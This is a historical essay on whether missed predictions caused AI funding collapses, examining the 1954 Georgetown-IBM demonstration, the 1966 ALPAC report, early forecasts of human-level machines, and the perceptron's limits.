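# Missed Promises and AI Funding Collapses, from Machine Translation to AGI Timelines

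## How a missed promise could end AI funding

An AI winter is a period when funding for artificial intelligence research and interest in the field both fall. In the standard history there were two, usually dated 1974 to 1980 and 1987 into the 1990s, and both happened because sponsors left after machines failed to do what researchers had predicted they would soon do. Historians dispute the first winter. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, rejected it outright in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2023), and suspects that the 1974 to 1980 dates come more from online summaries than from scholarship. The term "AI winter" spread from a 1984 panel of AI researchers who feared a collapse was coming.

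Companies now raise money on predictions that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people at most intellectual work, will arrive by a certain date. If the standard explanation of earlier funding collapses is right, missing one of those dates could be enough to make investors pull out. So it matters whether missed promises caused the earlier collapses or only came before them.

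*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes a recurring cycle. An apparent breakthrough leads researchers to predict rapid progress, commercial success and, before long, "true AI". Governments and companies share the enthusiasm and fund the work. Then progress stalls, and the funding and jobs disappear. In Mitchell's account, the first cycle ran from the bold forecasts of around 1960 to damning assessments by the British and American governments in 1973, after which funding dropped sharply in both countries. The second began in the early 1980s with large state programmes in Japan and the United States and with expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task. It ended before the decade was over. When Mitchell finished her PhD in 1990, she was advised not to use the term "artificial intelligence" on job applications.

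Other histories fit this pattern less well. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, compared several of them for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project and found that they disagree about the 1970s. Some date the start of an AI winter to around 1973. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher and author of one of the histories, calls roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" and says the prospect of useful applications kept overall funding up. The histories disagree partly about whose funding to count, because a few famous laboratories depended on large defence contracts that most of the field never had.

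### Why the field lived on promises

AI's first grant was a small one of $7,500, which the Rockefeller Foundation agreed in 1955 to put towards a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. The workshop, held the next year, launched the field under its present name. Industry also provided some early support, but according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), an internal IBM report of about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for AI, and the company's interest cooled. From 1962 the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, renamed DARPA in the early 1970s), which funds research for the American military, turned a handful of small projects into a large field. It supplied the bulk of American support for AI from the 1960s through the 1990s.

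Haigh gives three reasons why this made AI unusually exposed. The work was concentrated in a few well-connected laboratories, it needed large and expensive computers, and for decades it produced almost nothing with clear commercial potential to attract other backers. The field's health therefore depended on persuading rich sponsors that "spectacular success was just around the corner".

ARPA backed groups it knew, without holding formal competitions or demanding specific deliverables. Project MAC, a computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), put about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget into AI, with few specific objectives, according to the National Research Council. J.C.R. Licklider, who ran ARPA's computing office, defended the spending by arguing that AI was a key to better military command and control systems. The arrangement was wonderful for researchers,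 but a laboratory with no customers or agreed milestones has trouble proving that it has done what it was paid to do, and its sponsor is left to judge it against its original ambitions.

Haigh points out that people also made overoptimistic predictions about computer graphics and databases in the same years, and those fields eventually met and surpassed those predictions. Both fields had products to sell in the meantime, and a customer who finds a database useful does not much care what its inventor predicted years earlier.

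### How a promise becomes a requirement

The sociology of expectations, a small branch of social science, studies how predictions affect the present, whether or not they turn out to be accurate. Its founding editorial, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), treats expectations as "performative". Nerlich (2017) explains that portraying a future in a certain way prompts actions in the present, such as investments, that help make that future more likely. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, add that this matters most before a technology has a market, when it still needs funding but hasn't been shown to be useful. AI was in that position for its first quarter-century.

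The part of the theory most relevant to funding is Van Lente's central claim in *Promising technology* (1993) that promises turn into requirements. At first, a promise attracts attention because it is broad, and nobody is obliged to fulfil it. Funders and users then translate it into something specific enough to fund, and researchers get money and some freedom to work. The sponsors judge the field's progress against that specification. Support grows along with the promise if the results are good, and falls if poor results force researchers to qualify or drop it.

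Competition speeds this up. In membrane filtration, one of the technologies in which researchers traced the process, engineers justified their work by asking what Shell was planning and what Japan was funding. Each organisation took the others' spending as evidence that the promise was real. Presumably, sponsors can also take another sponsor's exit as evidence against the promise.

A missed promise could also lead to a bigger one. The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled that colleagues who had promised ARPA too much and delivered less felt they couldn't promise less in their next proposal, so they promised more.

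A funder's requirements can also change while the research is going well. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) built a mobile robot called Shakey as part of a programme to develop machines that could gather information in hostile surroundings. The project produced lasting methods for automated planning and machine vision. The National Research Council records that SRI's programme still drew substantial criticism when the funder's expectations changed. A simple boom-and-bust story does not explain this criticism, since the research was succeeding.

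The harm a missed promise does to a field seems to depend on the institutions and commitments the field has built by then. Hydrogen technology offers a comparison from outside computing. After ten years of hype, its researchers struggled to raise money, especially private money, and felt that their own earlier overpromising was hurting them, according to Bakker and Budde in *The Potential and Risks of Technological Hypes*. *Technological hype and disappointment* (2012), which examines the same episode, finds that most of the damage occurred where high expectations had not yet led to stable institutions and long-term commitments. Stationary fuel cells had their own hype around 2001, but innovation work on them continued largely unaffected after expectations fell. A broken promise may therefore harm some projects much more than others because of differences in contracts, departments and laws,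 regardless of how badly the technology fell short.

### Promises, misses and collapses

A *capability promise* is a public prediction that machines will be able to do a stated thing, usually by a stated date. Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, made one in 1957 when he predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. An *economic promise* is about effects such as revenue, jobs or productivity, for example the claim that expert systems would save companies money.

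An economic promise can fail even when the promised capability arrives. An expert system might do exactly what its makers said and still cost more to maintain than it saved. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercially useful programs for narrow purposes rather than human-level machines. Investors were probably not counting on a thinking machine, so the failure to build one is a poor explanation for the end of that boom.

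A *visible miss* is a promise that the people paying for the work can see has failed. Several carmakers named 2020 as the year they would bring self-driving cars to market, so anyone could check that year whether they had. By contrast, John McCarthy, another of the founders, told an interviewer in 1977 that AI would take "five to 500 years", a range so wide that no sponsor could have seen the forecast fail. Dates do seem to matter. *On the relation between communication and innovation activities*, a comparison of hybrid and fuel-cell vehicles, reports that enthusiasm for these technologies collapsed when companies could not meet their optimistic announcements within the time they had proposed.

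A *funding collapse* is a large, lasting drop in money for a line of AI work, such as the end of American support for machine translation after 1966. Brief dips and shifts of money from one kind of AI to another do not count. The *trigger* is the event that prompts funders to withdraw, which for machine translation was a critical report by a government-sponsored panel. The trigger may differ from the deeper causes that made funders willing to withdraw.

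### Four questions for each case

The same four questions apply to every episode, from machine translation to driverless cars:

1. What did researchers or companies promise, to whom, and by when?
2. Could the people paying see that the promise had failed?
3. Did the funder cite the failure when it cut the money?
4. What else would explain the cut?

The last two are there because the order of events alone is weak evidence of cause. New fields routinely overpromise. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars who study the subject, observes that early hype is often vastly out of proportion to what follows. If that is normal, a broken promise will precede almost every funding cut, whatever caused the cut, and many renewals too.

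A funding cut that follows a missed promise may have another cause. According to Haigh, the US Congress barred ARPA in 1973 from paying for work not directly related to military needs, out of a Vietnam-era worry that the military had too much power over university research. Under that rule, a laboratory could lose its contract even if it had kept every promise. A critical report can also be mistaken for the cause of a cut when the funder commissioned it after deciding to cut, which is how Haigh reads the British case of 1973.

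A funder's own explanation is the best direct evidence of why it cut funding, but it is not always reliable. Officials tend to give the reason that is easiest to defend, and "the machines do not work" is easier to defend than "we needed the money elsewhere". Others lose faith in a field and let the contracts lapse without a statement explaining why. Comparing the cut with other funding decisions can help identify the cause. If the same funder also cut neighbouring work that had not missed its promises, a general budget cut is the more likely cause. If other funders saw the same failure and kept paying, the failure was not enough by itself to end funding.

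### Why the remembered cases mislead

The best-known episodes are remembered because a broken promise and a funding cut came close together. To learn whether one causes the other, a historian would also need to study cases where only one of them happened, but hardly anyone writes about those.

Simon's ten-year deadline for a computer chess champion passed in 1967 without one, and a machine first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. Simon's university, Carnegie, still went on to win substantial ARPA funding by the 1970s, which Haigh credits with fuelling the rise of the whole institution. IBM had lost interest in AI by about 1960, well before the deadline. The standard account of the AI winters leaves out both Carnegie's later funding and IBM's loss of interest.

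A few bad years at MIT could also be remembered as bad years for AI as a whole. Any slowdown in defence money hit a few elite laboratories hardest, and Haigh notes that their researchers and graduates were the most likely to give keynotes and write memoirs.

The surviving predictions are also a poor sample. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in one widely used collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Some of the best-known early quotations also sound less wild in context. Expert opinion was more sober in a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Of these, 27% expected human-level systems within 20 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50. A funder who consulted experts in 1972 would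 have heard plenty of caution, so it is hard to say that such a funder was simply deceived.

Brown and Michael describe a common tendency to redefine earlier expectations to fit how things turned out, and to credit or blame the technology itself while forgetting the organisational accidents on which its future once depended. A researcher who lost a grant in 1974 may sincerely remember that everybody could see the promises failing. Letters, budgets and reports written before the funding stopped are better evidence than such recollections.

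All of this tends to make the link between missed promises and lost funding look tighter than it was. Six well-known cases cannot show how likely a missed promise is to end funding, but with good enough records they can show whether one did in a particular case.

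## Machine translation and the 1966 ALPAC report

Machine translation left better records than most episodes cited as AI funding collapses. In January 1954 its promoters gave a rough date for working systems. In 1966 a committee of scientists published what the systems cost, how long they took and how well people understood their output. American government support then largely stopped for about two decades.

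### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters a computer translating Russian into English at IBM's New York headquarters. An operator who knew no Russian punched the sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 printed English versions within seconds. In a front-page *New York Times* story, *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, Plumb (1954) saw "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store.

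Leon Dostert, who ran Georgetown's language institute, chose the sentences with the linguist Paul Garvin. Most were short statements about organic chemistry, and about a dozen covered general topics. IBM's press release gave the total as "more than sixty". Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* reconstructs 61 from surviving records, leaving out near-duplicates. The dictionary had 250 entries, counting word stems and endings separately, and contained only the vocabulary needed for these sentences. The system used six rules to choose between alternative translations and put the words in order.

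Dostert compared the demonstration to the Wright brothers' first flight at Kitty Hawk. He told reporters that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other, but that "five, perhaps three, years hence", computer translation in important fields of several languages "may well be an accomplished fact". Cuthbert Hurd of IBM expected a purpose-built translating machine on the same schedule. Dostert also guessed that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. These forecasts were hedged, but they implied working systems between 1957 and 1959.

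Dostert wanted to attract research money, and he succeeded. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), whose director was his friend, sent Georgetown about $400,000 over three years through the National Science Foundation, and nearly $1.5 million later.

### How the program translated a sentence

Each dictionary entry had one or two English equivalents and up to three numerical codes. The first code selected a rule. The other two were markers for the rules attached to neighbouring words to find. One of the reporters' favourite sentences, in Georgetown's spelling, was *Vyelyichyina ugla opryedyelyayetsya otnoshyenyiyem dlyini dugi k radyiusu*. Hutchins traces how the program handled it:

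1. *Vyelyichyina* had one equivalent, "magnitude", so the program copied it out.
2. The program split *ugla* into a stem, *ugl-* ("coal" or "angle"), and an ending, *-a* ("of" or nothing).
3. Code 121 on the stem meant "check the next entry: if it has marker 221, take the first equivalent, and if it has 222, take the second". The ending had 222, so the program chose "angle".
4. Code 131 on the ending meant "look back for marker 23". There was none, so the program chose "of" and moved it in front of the noun, giving "of angle".
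5. *Opryedyelyayetsya* had one equivalent, "is determined".
6. The stem *otnoshyenyi-* could be "relation" or "the relation". Its rule found marker 25 on the next word and chose "the relation". The ending *-yem* supplied "by", which moved to the front.
7. The endings of *dlyini* and *dugi* worked as in step 4, giving "of length" and "of arc".
8. *K* could be "to" or "for". Marker 221 on the stem of *radyiusu* selected "to". *K* itself had marker 23, so the ending *-u* added nothing.

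The printer produced "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius."

The program had no information about angles or coal. It chose "angle" rather than "coal" because "of coal" has a different ending in Russian, *uglya*. The word "the" appeared because Garvin had put the right marker on a later word. Some of the coding was very contrived. By Hutchins's account, an elaborate chain of codes in another sentence served only to avoid the phrase "place of target". The sample had no questions, negatives or compound sentences. Georgetown's enlarged team studied the 1954 coding and gave up on the approach within a few months.

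### Why more rules were not enough

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom MIT had hired in 1951 to survey the prospects for machine translation, became its best-known critic. His 1960 survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, includes the sentence "The box was in the pen" in a short story about a boy called John who looks for his toy box and finally finds it.

"Pen" can mean a writing instrument or a child's playpen, and many languages have separate words for them. In "The box was in the pen", readers choose the playpen because they know that a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. A Georgetown-style rule couldn't make that choice from the surrounding words, because they are the same in "The pen was in the box", where "pen" probably means the writing instrument. A programmer could add a rule for pens and boxes, but the next sentence would depend on a different fact about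 different objects. Bar-Hillel concluded that a translating machine would need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary, and called that idea "utterly chimerical". His criticism was aimed at fully automatic, high-quality translation, and he was much more hopeful about people and machines sharing the work.

The systems of the mid-1960s had this trouble. The Russian word *luk* means both "onion" and "bow". In a list of seeds used in space experiments, the US Air Force's system printed "onion/bow" between peas and pine, leaving the reader to choose. Another system translated the Russian term for guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets". Victor Yngve, who led MIT's translation project, wrote in 1964 that the field had come up against a "semantic barrier" and that adequate translation would have to wait until machines could understand the text.

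Current language models, which learned from enormous amounts of text, translate Bar-Hillel's sentence easily. His objection turned out to apply to the hand-written rules that funders were paying for in 1960 rather than to machines in general.

### What ALPAC compared

The Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation were the main sponsors of machine translation research. In October 1963 the foundation's director, acting for all three, asked the National Academy of Sciences for a committee to advise them on research and development in the field. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, first met in April 1964. According to Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996), two of its members were former machine translation researchers who had become disillusioned with the field's progress.

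ALPAC's *Language and Machines*, published in November 1966, held that an agency could justify funding machine translation either as challenging science relevant to its mission or as development with a clear promise of early savings or better performance. The committee concluded that agencies had mostly funded the work for the second reason, so it compared the machines with the human translators the government could hire instead.

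For a hypothetical agency that needed 11 million Russian words translated a year, ALPAC estimated:

| Method | Yearly cost | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Staff translators | $440,000 | Good |
| Machine output corrected by an editor | $400,000 | Fair |
| Contract translators | $350,000 | Fair to good |
| Human translators with computer-made glossaries | $310,000 | Excellent |
| Joint Publications Research Service | $240,000 | Fair |
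| Uncorrected machine output | a little over $80,000 | Unsatisfactory |

The Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that sent work to part-time specialists at home, promised 50 pages in 15 days. The Air Force's translation machine in Ohio took 109 days to deliver an average document and 44 days for an urgent one, mostly because documents waited for editing and production.

John Carroll, a psychologist on the committee, measured translation quality by having 18 Harvard undergraduates rate sentences from 1 (hopelessly unintelligible) to 9 (perfectly clear). Average ratings ranged from 7.36 to 8.30 for three human translations and from 4.73 to 5.72 for three machine translations. A score of 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea only after considerable study. In a separate test on physics texts, people reading uncorrected machine output were 21% slower than people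 reading a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

Uncorrected output was still very cheap, so ALPAC calculated whether the savings outweighed the readers' lost time. The saving per 1,000 words was

S = C_H − C_M − W × N × (T_M − T_H)

where C_H and C_M are the costs of human and machine translation, W is a reader's hourly pay, N is the number of readers, and T_M and T_H are the hours needed to read each version. With ALPAC's figures this becomes 21.60 − 7.63 − (10 × N × 0.08), or 13.97 − 0.80N dollars. The machine saves money up to 17 readers and loses it from 18 onwards. One agency routinely made 175 copies of most of its translations. ALPAC counted every copy as a reader, which seems too harsh on the machine, since the committee complained elsewhere about translations that nobody read.

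ALPAC also found no shortage of translators. The Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in a typical month. The whole government spent only about $13 million a year on translation. The committee thought the agencies were trying to meet a "nonexistent need through nonexistent machine translation", and it saw "no immediate or predictable prospect" of a useful system.

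### What it advised and what the funders did

ALPAC recommended funding two areas. The first was computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, including translation experiments. The committee wanted agencies to fund it as science, whether or not it helped practical translation. The second was better translation by any means, such as faster production, quality tests and machine aids for human translators. The West German military already had a computer that printed a glossary for each document, and translators without a glossary took 66% longer on average.

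Harvey Brooks, who chaired the Academy's science policy committee, reported a fear that agencies would take the report as a reason to stop funding computational linguistics too. Pierce therefore wrote a statement proposing $2.5 to $3 million a year for the field, spread over four or five centres. That was more than the roughly $2 million a year the government had been spending on machine translation and related work.

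People largely forgot the ALPAC report's first recommendation, which concerned computational linguistics. Hutchins lists nine recommendations about practical translation but leaves this one out. A blog post, *These can be aptly compared with the challenges, problems, and insights* (2008), quotes a survey whose author went back to the report and was surprised to find a positive message in it.

Funders responded more harshly than ALPAC had advised. The committee had called it wise to "press forward undaunted, in the name of science", but by Hutchins's account, substantial American funding ended for some twenty years and interest in the subject became "almost shameful". The three sponsors had commissioned the review together, so the report reached nearly everyone funding the research.

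ALPAC put total spending up to 1965 at $19.8 million: $11.9 million from the military, $6.6 million from the National Science Foundation and $1.3 million from the CIA. Hutchins thinks $12 to $13 million is a more accurate figure for American translation research, because the larger total included computer equipment, loosely related linguistics and the committee's own $59,000.

Some of the decline in funding came before the report. The Air Force, the largest single source, increased its spending from $400,000 in 1956 to $1.5 million in 1959, cut it to $561,000 by 1962, raised it to $2 million in 1964, and cut it again to $680,000 in 1965. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, and Harvard's ended in 1964. Georgetown, whose work ALPAC singled out for criticism, had received no funding since 1963.

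The decline in machine translation research after 1966 is easier to see in the number of projects than in funding figures. Nelson (1967), reporting on ALPAC for *Science*, found only a small number of American institutions still working on machine translation, among them the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA. Wayne State University's project lasted until 1972 and the one at Texas until 1975.

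### Who else might have wanted it

Hutchins objects that ALPAC considered only the needs of American government agencies, which mainly wanted Russian documents in English, and ignored other languages and the needs of business. Hutchins also thinks ALPAC was unfair to compare the clumsy output of 1964 with the smooth sentences of 1954, because the 1954 program was built only to translate those sentences and two of the four newer systems were still experimental.

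These are good objections to the report's scope, but Hutchins agrees that the translations were poor and that ALPAC was right to be sceptical. The narrow scope mattered because a sponsor with different needs could reasonably keep funding the same technology. Washington had plenty of cheap Russian translators, but Canada had to publish in both English and French, and from 1977 it used a system called Météo to translate public weather forecasts. The European Commission, which had to work in several languages, bought an American system, Systran, in 1976. Even the US Air Force replaced its old translation machine with Systran in 1970.

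Research also continued abroad. Khlyustova's *From the Magnetic Drum to the Babylonian Fish* says that the pessimism after ALPAC mainly affected the United States. The German company Siemens paid to revive the Texas project in 1978, and Hutchins's *Machine Translation* dates the field's wider recovery to the 1980s.

### Was the missed promise the reason?

Dostert's forecast gave a date, so the sponsors could see that it had failed. By 1959 no system translated ordinary scientific text without human help. When Georgetown tried to produce useful translations in 1962, people had to correct them, and the result cost more and took slightly longer than human translation.

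Funding continued after the date passed. The National Science Foundation grants listed by ALPAC total about $650,000 for 1961 and about $1.5 million for 1964, five years after the latest date Dostert had given. ALPAC's chapter on the state of machine translation doesn't mention the forecast, but it calls the early demonstrations "deceptively encouraging" and treats the need for human correction as proof that the technology had failed.

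The committee gave the lack of demand at least as much weight as the poor quality of the output. Its members wrote that their attitude might have been different if there had been "some pressing need for machine translation". If there had been a real shortage of Russian translators, they might well have recommended carrying on despite the bad output.

Other explanations for the cut look weaker. A general squeeze on research funding doesn't fit well, since Pierce was asking for more money for a neighboring field. The agencies had already stopped funding several projects, but there is little sign that they had settled on the verdict in advance, as Haigh argues British officials had before the Lighthill report of 1973.

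The ALPAC report only partly supports the usual reading. A broken promise helped end the funding, and the report was the trigger. But the promise that mattered was economic. Machines were supposed to translate more cheaply or quickly than people, and the Joint Publications Research Service was providing human translations for $16 per 1,000 English words.

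## Predictions of human-level machines and American funding, 1957 to 1976

Leon Dostert had promised his sponsors only a machine that translated Russian, but in the same years the founders of AI were predicting machines that could do almost any intellectual work. None of those machines arrived on time, and between 1969 and 1976 three kinds of American funding shrank or stopped: money for neural networks, ARPA's open-ended grants to AI laboratories, and a five-year programme on speech understanding. The standard explanation, that sponsors lost patience with the predictions, fits some of these cuts much better than others.

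### What the founders predicted

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon gave the banquet address at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. His co-author was Allen Newell, with whom he had written some of the first AI programs, and the text appeared the next year as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Operations research, the use of mathematics to plan such things as production schedules, had mostly dealt with problems that an analyst could state in numbers and solve by a known method. Executives spend most of their time on messier ones, such as drafting a sick-leave policy. Simon told his audience that computers could now start on those too, and made four predictions for the next ten years:

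- A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

Simon also said that there were "now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create", and predicted that the range of problems they could handle would match that of the human mind "in a visible future". Muehlhauser points out that Simon gave no date for this broader prediction.

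Simon admitted that the evidence was thin. In the extracts reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), he warns that successful programs of this kind are "still very few". One had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, and another, by Newell, Simon and the programmer J.C. Shaw, found proofs of theorems. A third was designing small electric motors for a manufacturer, a fourth played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and one at the University of Illinois composed music in the style of Palestrina.

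Simon's most quoted forecast, from 1960, was that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". It appears in an essay on whether machines would manage the corporation of 1985, next to a passage on comparative advantage, the principle that a job should go to whoever is relatively better at it. If a machine does accounts a hundred times faster than a clerk but sweeps stairs only twice as fast, the machine should do the accounts and the clerk should sweep. Simon expected people to keep jobs in rough surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment, along with some problem solving and face-to-face services. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, finds that these predictions about work "hold up remarkably well".

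Muehlhauser thinks the passage makes it unclear whether Simon was predicting human-level machines at all. That reading seems a bit generous, because the clerk keeps a job even if the machine is better at everything. The passage limits only how Simon expected employers to use the machines. Haigh's article in Communications of the ACM quotes another 1960 statement by Simon, that in much less than 25 years there would be the "technical capability of substituting machines for any and all human functions in organizations". That prediction failed, though Simon's economic forecast did rather well.

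I.J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, gave dates for a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He called it an ultraintelligent machine, and expected it to design still better machines in an "explosion" of progress. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he wrote that human survival depended on building one early. His dates changed over the years:

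| Year of forecast | What Good expected | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain", if anyone built one within a century | 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, so 1972 to 1989 |
| 1962 | A machine that sets off the explosion, for about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | By the end of the century |
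| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 |

Between 1959 and 1970, the midpoint of Good's predicted range moved about fifteen years later, so he expected a longer wait for the machine in 1970 than he had in 1959.

Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he made a firmer prediction, writing that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". On most readings of "a generation", that deadline passed in the 1990s.

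The most extreme prediction of the period may have been made up. In November 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, the mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in "from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Muehlhauser points out that Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that Shakey could explore the Moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Although the quotation is poor evidence of what Minsky believed, it suggests what a reader of *Life* in 1970, perhaps including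 a member of Congress, might have thought AI researchers were promising.

### What a sponsor could have known

Besides Simon's and Minsky's predictions, ARPA had those of J.C.R. Licklider, who took charge of its computing office in 1962. His 1960 paper "Man-Computer Symbiosis" cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily useful thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider expected people and computers to work as partners until then. He guessed that the partnership would last 15 years, but added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". Licklider, who made ARPA the field's main sponsor, was therefore prepared to wait for machines that could think on their own, and had a use for computers in the meantime.

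Others were openly doubtful. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky and John McCarthy tried to win over John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, who later chaired the ALPAC committee on machine translation. Minsky said he would bet that an IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, is harder to classify because he made both optimistic and sceptical statements. Mitchell lists him among the optimists because he said in 1961 that something close to the robot of science fiction would emerge from a laboratory within 10 or 15 years. Muehlhauser counts him among the sceptics. At the 1961 panel, Shannon suggested that translation and pattern recognition might need a different type of computer, and in 1963 he wrote that the problem of machines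 smarter than people was "a long way in the future".

The best evidence of wider opinion is the 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists. Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, published it in *Nature* in 1973, in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27% expected a computer with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected one in 20 to 50 years, and the rest expected a longer wait. About three-quarters therefore expected no such machine before 1992. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, almost everyone in the poll expected to wait more than 20 years. The two accounts differ over whether respondents who chose 20 years meant "by then" or "after then". Because the poll followed several years of disappointment, it is a poor guide to what the same people would have said in 1960.

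In 1973 McCarthy, a founder of the field who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, expressed similar doubts in a memo, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, apparently written for a meeting about government support. He still expected machines to do any intellectual task eventually, but he called progress in theory "disappointingly slow" and wrote that nobody understood intelligence well enough to plan a programme with a good chance of producing it in a given time. He was more hopeful about computer vision, which he thought was probably good enough to develop for factories, cars and the military.

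### Why small successes looked like progress

The programs Simon described in 1957 were real, but it was a mistake to treat each one as a step towards general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the critic of machine translation. The fallacy is to assume that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" towards AI since their first programs, so that even a trivial improvement counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the Moon, an analogy Mitchell repeats.

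The mistake came partly from a belief, held by many early researchers, that understanding what makes great chess possible would mean understanding the core of human thought. The many brilliant chess players who are unexceptional at everything else might have made them doubt this.

Results on small problems also don't show how fast the work grows on large ones. A program that chooses among 30 options at each step has to consider 30⁴, or 810,000, sequences to plan four steps ahead, and 30⁸, or about 656 billion, to plan eight. It can do well at four steps and be useless at eight, even on a computer a thousand times faster. Researchers call this the combinatorial explosion, and Michie described it as the field's "natural enemy".

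He illustrated it with a puzzle of McCarthy's, in which the solver removes two squares from opposite corners of a checkerboard and tries to cover the remaining 62 with 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares. A program that tries one arrangement after another will get lost, and on an 80-by-80 board it has no hope. A person may notice that the two missing corners had the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Since every domino covers one square of each colour, no arrangement can work. The same argument applies to the 80-by-80 board. Searching small boards faster would not have brought a program any closer to finding this argument. During the 1970s, researchers applied a new mathematical theory of difficulty to AI's main problems and found, as Haigh recounts, that for most of them no known method avoided this kind of growth in the hardest cases.

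Researchers also misjudged which problems were hard. Apollo's guidance computer could get astronauts to the Moon and back because simple equations describe almost everything that matters on that trip. Michie thought a trip to the tobacconist and back would be much harder for a machine, since the stairs may be blocked or the front door locked. People overlook the difficulty because they have practised such things all their lives. Mitchell makes the same point by quoting Minsky's later remark that in AI "easy things are hard".

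Researchers also chose names that made their programs sound more capable than they were. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained about colleagues who called the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something.

Sponsors could have read much of this criticism as early as 1965, when Dreyfus set out his objections in "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a report for the RAND Corporation, the Air Force's research institute, where Newell and Simon had begun working together. Muehlhauser expected to find the report unconvincing but concluded that it was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus was sometimes careless, writing that a task was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed in the style of the day. AI researchers mostly ignored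 the report or misdescribed it. Muehlhauser guesses that an analyst at a large funder who spent more than 40 hours on the question would have ended up about as cautious as Shannon and Pierce. ARPA nevertheless kept funding AI research for years after 1965.

Mitchell also applied the first-step argument to the neural networks of 2021. It is now less convincing for them, because single models have since become good at a very wide range of tasks. It still applies to the hand-written programs of the 1960s, most of which could do only one thing.

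### Neural networks after the perceptron

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, a device that learned from examples to sort patterns into classes. The US Navy funded the work and held a demonstration in 1958. According to the *New York Times*, the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, make copies of itself and be "conscious of its existence". Rosenblatt's forecast was more modest. He suggested that the machine might eventually learn, make decisions and translate languages, but like the Navy, he gave no date.

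A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a number called a weight and adds up the results. It outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. After each mistake in training, a rule adjusts the weights to bring the total closer to giving the right answer. In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert proved that simple perceptrons have severe limits.

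The best-known example is exclusive-or, a function that equals 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. To compute exclusive-or, the perceptron has to satisfy four conditions:

1. Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ t.
2. Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > t.
3. Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > t.
4. Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

Adding conditions 2 and 3 gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is zero or more, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts condition 4. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find them. On a graph, the four pairs of inputs are the corners of a square, and a perceptron has only one straight line to separate the corners where it outputs 1 from those where it outputs 0. Exclusive-or is 1 at two opposite corners, and no straight line separates them from the other two.

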